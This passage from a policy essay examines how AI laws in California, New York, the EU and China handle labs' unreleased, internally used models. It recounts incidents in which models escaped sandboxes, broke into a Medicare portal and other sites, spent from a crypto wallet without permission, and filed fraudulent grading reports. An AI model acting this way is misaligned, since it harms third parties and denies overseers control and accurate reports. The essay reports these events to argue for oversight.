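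| What happens on default | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | For high-risk systems, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher | No launch, forced removal, fines and, in extreme cases, prosecution |

The size of the fine matters less than the chance that someone will notice a violation. New York's fine is small for a large employer, and the city's reliance on complaints weakens it further. EU authorities will be able to use the database to choose which claimed exemptions to examine, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but they have no such list of products whose makers registered nothing. In China a missing filing number is easy to spot, because an app store can ask for the number without knowing how the algorithm works.

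That check works only for services the public can reach. If an employer buys software to rank applicants and only its own recruiters use it, the Chinese filing rules would probably not apply. In New York, the employer would publish an audit if it thought the ranking outweighed its other criteria. In the EU, from December 2027, the seller would have to register the product and the employer would have to tell applicants about it, but neither would have to disclose publicly which employer was using it.

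## AI laboratories' internal deployments

AI developers use their own models before anyone else can, often for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In those seven months the public had no register entry to read, no product to test and no right to request OpenAI's documents.

A model can do harm before its release, or even if its developer never releases it. Staff use models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, so a flaw in one can weaken the company's security or carry over into the next model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research add that a company could use AI to speed up its own research and gain a lead without outsiders knowing. Internal models may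 also have fewer safeguards. An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 lacked those typical of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Most disclosure rules apply only once a model is released. Like product law, they protect customers, and regulators can see when a release happens. China's filing rules apply to services for the public, and most of the EU AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. A model that only its developer uses has no customers or launch date, so these rules generally don't cover it.

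### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

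California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. By 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must advise on updating the definitions.

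| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Yearly review | Everyone |
| Transparency report on a model | On release | Everyone |
| Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
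| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | The police or another suitable authority |

This law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use never needs a transparency report. The public can read a company's general approach to assessing internal use, the state receives a summary of the results, and only the company sees the full assessment.

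The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act does not require it to review the summaries of internal-use risk, so an official could legally file a summary unread. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government does not mention the summaries either.

### Secret filings

A public records request would not help, because the Act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Few companies are large enough to be covered by the Act, so the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous. The report need not mention the internal-use summaries.

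Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Legislators removed that requirement in amendments of 5 September 2025. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the amended bill, which the governor signed on 29 September. A company's public framework must still describe how it manages these risks, but the company now sends its assessment results to the state in confidence.

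California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any law that limits access to public records. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, the legislature's justification was that publishing the filings could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an incident report secret while officials are dealing with the incident, but a weaker reason to keep every quarterly summary secret permanently. The amendment may also have been a concession. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, TechNet and other trade groups had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

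The Act has a less drastic rule for documents that developers publish. A developer may black out trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. If legislators had applied the same rule to the summaries, readers could have seen where information was missing, as they can in DWP's record of its fraud model.

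The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the Attorney General sues. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act's fines don't apply to them. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### New York and the European Union

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law follows California's more closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

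The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they don't have to send the full report on a model to the European Commission's AI Office until they put the model on the market.

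| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher |

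The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's system of disclosure to regulators. This contrast holds for released models, but California requires almost as little public disclosure about internal use as the EU does.

The AI Act can apply to internal use. Its preamble exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might not qualify, though the company might argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves.

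### How OpenAI came to publish its incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then reviewed its records for similar behaviour, but outsiders found the next case before OpenAI did.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective noticed about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written the posts. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had already covered the incident that week, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026).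 On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident.

Eleven days later, the company disclosed six other incidents and published a procedure for reporting more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure, under which any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but the procedure provides no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

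*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June. The four newest entries all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found but had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September, and the public learned of it in October, about 16 weeks after the payment.

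OpenAI can disclose incidents much faster. On 6 October, a model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings, and OpenAI disclosed this within ten days. Slow detection was therefore probably the main cause of the earlier delays. The targets of six and 12 days don't address this, since OpenAI can meet them even when an incident goes unnoticed for months.

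The dates of the earliest incidents are less clear. Forlini dates the first to January 2026. Fried and Sabin report that models had uploaded files to public websites in both October and January, so Forlini may have used the later date. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six as behaviour "observed in the last six months". Neither date fits that description, unless OpenAI is referring to when it noticed the behaviour.

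These reports are detailed, and some include the reasoning a model wrote while it worked. In the cryptocurrency case, the model described the money as "effectively abandoned". Few companies or governments disclose so much about a mistake. But outsiders can seldom check the reports, because the records are on OpenAI's servers. For example, OpenAI did not name the government website from which a model took 24 years of hospital bed data, so only that website's owner could compare the report with its own logs.

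The list is also a poor guide to how many incidents there have been. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so 19 reports could in principle account for all the warnings, but nobody outside OpenAI can match the warnings to the reports.

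The reported incidents mostly came from training and evaluation, before anyone relied on the models for real work. A register that listed only the models staff use in their jobs would omit these incidents, even though they had already affected people elsewhere.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the best-documented timeline. OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the benefits agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

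| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI knew, Australia did not | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Services Australia had OpenAI's email, the public did not know | 10 to 24 September | At most 14 |

The first two periods add up to 83 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 because it counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email.

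OpenAI sent its warning about the breach of an Australian health department website to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By 24 September the breach was public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

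OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. A company does need time to establish what its agent did, but OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a one-paragraph warning in the meantime, because someone else could have found the weakness in the agency's portal. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

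The number of affected Australian systems has also grown. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported four agencies in late September. By 10 October OpenAI had told the government about a sixth website, according to *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company had flown Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to Sydney to answer a parliamentary committee's questions. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) also covers his appearance.

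Services Australia could check part of OpenAI's account. With help from outside testers, its security staff confirmed that the weakness existed. The agency could examine its own server but could not search OpenAI's records for other Australian sites. OpenAI's own search covered billions of training and evaluation runs.

California's law would probably not have helped. The breach caused no deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer is also reportable, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and nothing in the published accounts suggests this happened. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, which would not have had to tell Services Australia.

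### Pauses that outsiders can't see

OpenAI has twice announced that it was slowing its own work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company said it was pausing some frontier training, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. The public therefore learned of a potentially dangerous capability before OpenAI sold the model.

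On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from another restricted environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this period. The news was public within about a week, including the failure of a shutdown mechanism, which TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

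In both cases OpenAI disclosed the pause itself, fairly quickly, and outsiders had to rely on its account. Customers notice when a company withdraws a product, but stopping a training run doesn't change how its chatbot works, and nobody outside can see whether the computers are idle or doing something else. An outside auditor would need records of which jobs ran, or the company's permission to monitor the computers.

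Better containment will make it harder for outsiders to discover when AI models misbehave. In October OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This sensible precaution should protect websites like DSEwiki, but researchers found the wiki incident only because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public site. If a model misbehaves entirely inside a company's network, the public will depend on the company or its staff to report it.

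### Anthropic's unreleased models

In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. On 7 April it announced Mythos, restricted access to selected organisations and published a long report on its tests. The report described episodes of misbehaviour and stated that staff had been using an early version since late February. Fortune's article therefore appeared about a month after internal deployment began, and Anthropic's announcement came about six weeks after.

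The official report contained far more than the leaked draft, but Anthropic chose when to publish it. The selected organisations could test how well the model found flaws in software, but could not check how it had behaved inside Anthropic.

Anthropic has tried one way of letting outsiders check such claims. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, along with a review by METR. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low, though it criticised some of the reasoning. An outside reviewer who can see confidential material gives better assurance than a company's word alone. However, Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the public could not read the assessment until the model had been in use for at least five months.

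At the Australian hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, Bot Mutiny reported. That may well be true, but the committee had no way to tell whether the search was thorough, and OpenAI's case shows that a developer can overlook a breach for weeks.

### Staff who leave or talk

Employees are the other source of information about internal use. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022, using GPT-4 before its release and without approval from a safety board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. The public learned of this about 18 months after the tests, and only because someone with inside knowledge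 had left OpenAI.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual.

Kokotajlo had taken a financial risk by speaking freely. In its exit agreements, OpenAI threatened to take away shares that former staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after Vox reported it.

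SB 53 now gives staff more protection, though mostly when they talk to officials. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

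These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such a job who sees a dangerous test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. Neither law gives a clear right to tell a journalist.

OpenAI (2026) makes much the same distinction in its policy on raising concerns. Staff may report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General, but the company forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, partly for national security reasons. It could easily regard an unannounced model as a trade secret. An employee who wants to follow the rules would then take the information to the Attorney General, and California law exempts that report from public records requests too.

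### Asking governments and reading company filings

AI laboratories do not have to answer information requests, but public bodies that correspond with them often do. Most of the Medicare timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages. An Australian minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November 2026, about two months after the breach became public, following a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The documents showed that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, and that government staff worried the company might announce it before they were ready.

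A journalist could try the same with an ordinary information request. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI says it is working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on misaligned models. Any public bodies among the 100 or more organisations it warned should also have its warning in their files. The journalist could start with the body covered by the most generous information law. If one country's agency refused to release a notice, another country's agency might have received a similar one.

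Information is harder to get from the government institutes that test unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a department covered by the Freedom of Information Act, but it can refuse requests on the grounds of national security, commercial interests or information received in confidence. America's equivalent can use Exemption 4 to withhold material that a laboratory supplied in confidence. Requesters have a better chance of getting documents that officials wrote themselves, such as a list of meetings or the dates of tests. The date of a test could be enough to show that a model was already in use inside a company.

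Stock market rules provide another way to learn about internal deployments now that Anthropic has gone public. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks that matter to investors, first in its prospectus and then in regular reports. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand over internal documents, so claims in securities filings are somewhat easier to check than those in a voluntary blog post.

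The rules are designed for investors, though. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them, so it might not apply if an Anthropic agent broke into a foreign government's website. Anthropic might also conclude that the incident was too small to affect its share price, even if it mattered a great deal to the website's users.

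### The argument for confidential reports

AI laboratories have a stronger argument for confidentiality than most public bodies. A full description of an incident could teach other people how to repeat it. If OpenAI had published details of the Medicare breach in August, before Services Australia had secured the portal, anyone could have tried the same thing. News of an unusually capable unreleased model could attract spies or thieves and help rivals guess a company's plans. Companies might also write more cautiously if they expected the public to read every assessment, as DWP argued about its own officials.

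These are good reasons to withhold methods, security arrangements and unfixed flaws, but weaker reasons to hide that a model exists, when staff began using it or whether an outside body has tested it. OpenAI named Astra and described its possible hacking ability before releasing it, so the company evidently thought the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks. An organisation can also wait to disclose a flaw until it has fixed it. Once Services Australia had secured its portal, for example, publishing the date of the breach could no longer help an attacker.

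Confidential reporting is also useful only if the regulator acts on the reports. A regulator that reads them closely, asks for the underlying assessments and warns affected governments could protect the public better than a web page that few people visit. SB 53 does not require any of this for internal-use summaries. Without published results, Californians can't tell whether their state uses the summaries to supervise the laboratories.

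### What a public register could list

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected outsiders, such as governments, information about internal deployment. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball went further in a 2024 Time article, arguing that developers should tell the public when they observe important new capabilities in unreleased models. EU law already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes, or is going to pass, a threshold of computing power, and requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. The list is meant to identify models, so it would not show how a company's staff use them.

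A register of internal deployments could be short, listing for each model a code name, the date staff first used it for real work, the broad kinds of work they used it for, whether it had reached one of the company's own danger thresholds, and who outside the company had tested it. The company could send more sensitive details to a regulator and note in the public entry that it had done so. SB 53 prevents California's cities from creating such a register for catastrophic risks, so the state or federal government would have to create it.

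Deciding which versions of a model need an entry would be difficult. During training a developer saves many versions, most of which nobody uses for long. If each one needed an entry, the important ones would be hard to find. If only finished models needed one, a company could keep a model officially unfinished while half its engineers relied on it. It would be better to require an entry for any version that more than, say, 100 employees had used in a week, or that could change the company's code without a person approving each change. Models in training would need a separate rule based on whether they can reach systems outside the company, since a test based on staff use would have missed the agent in the Medicare case.

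Someone would also have to check the register. Laboratories can log which employee or program uses which model, much as Clearview logged its police users. An auditor could draw a random sample from those logs and check whether each model was registered. This would give the public an estimate of the register's coverage without relying on the laboratory's word or requiring it to publish the logs.
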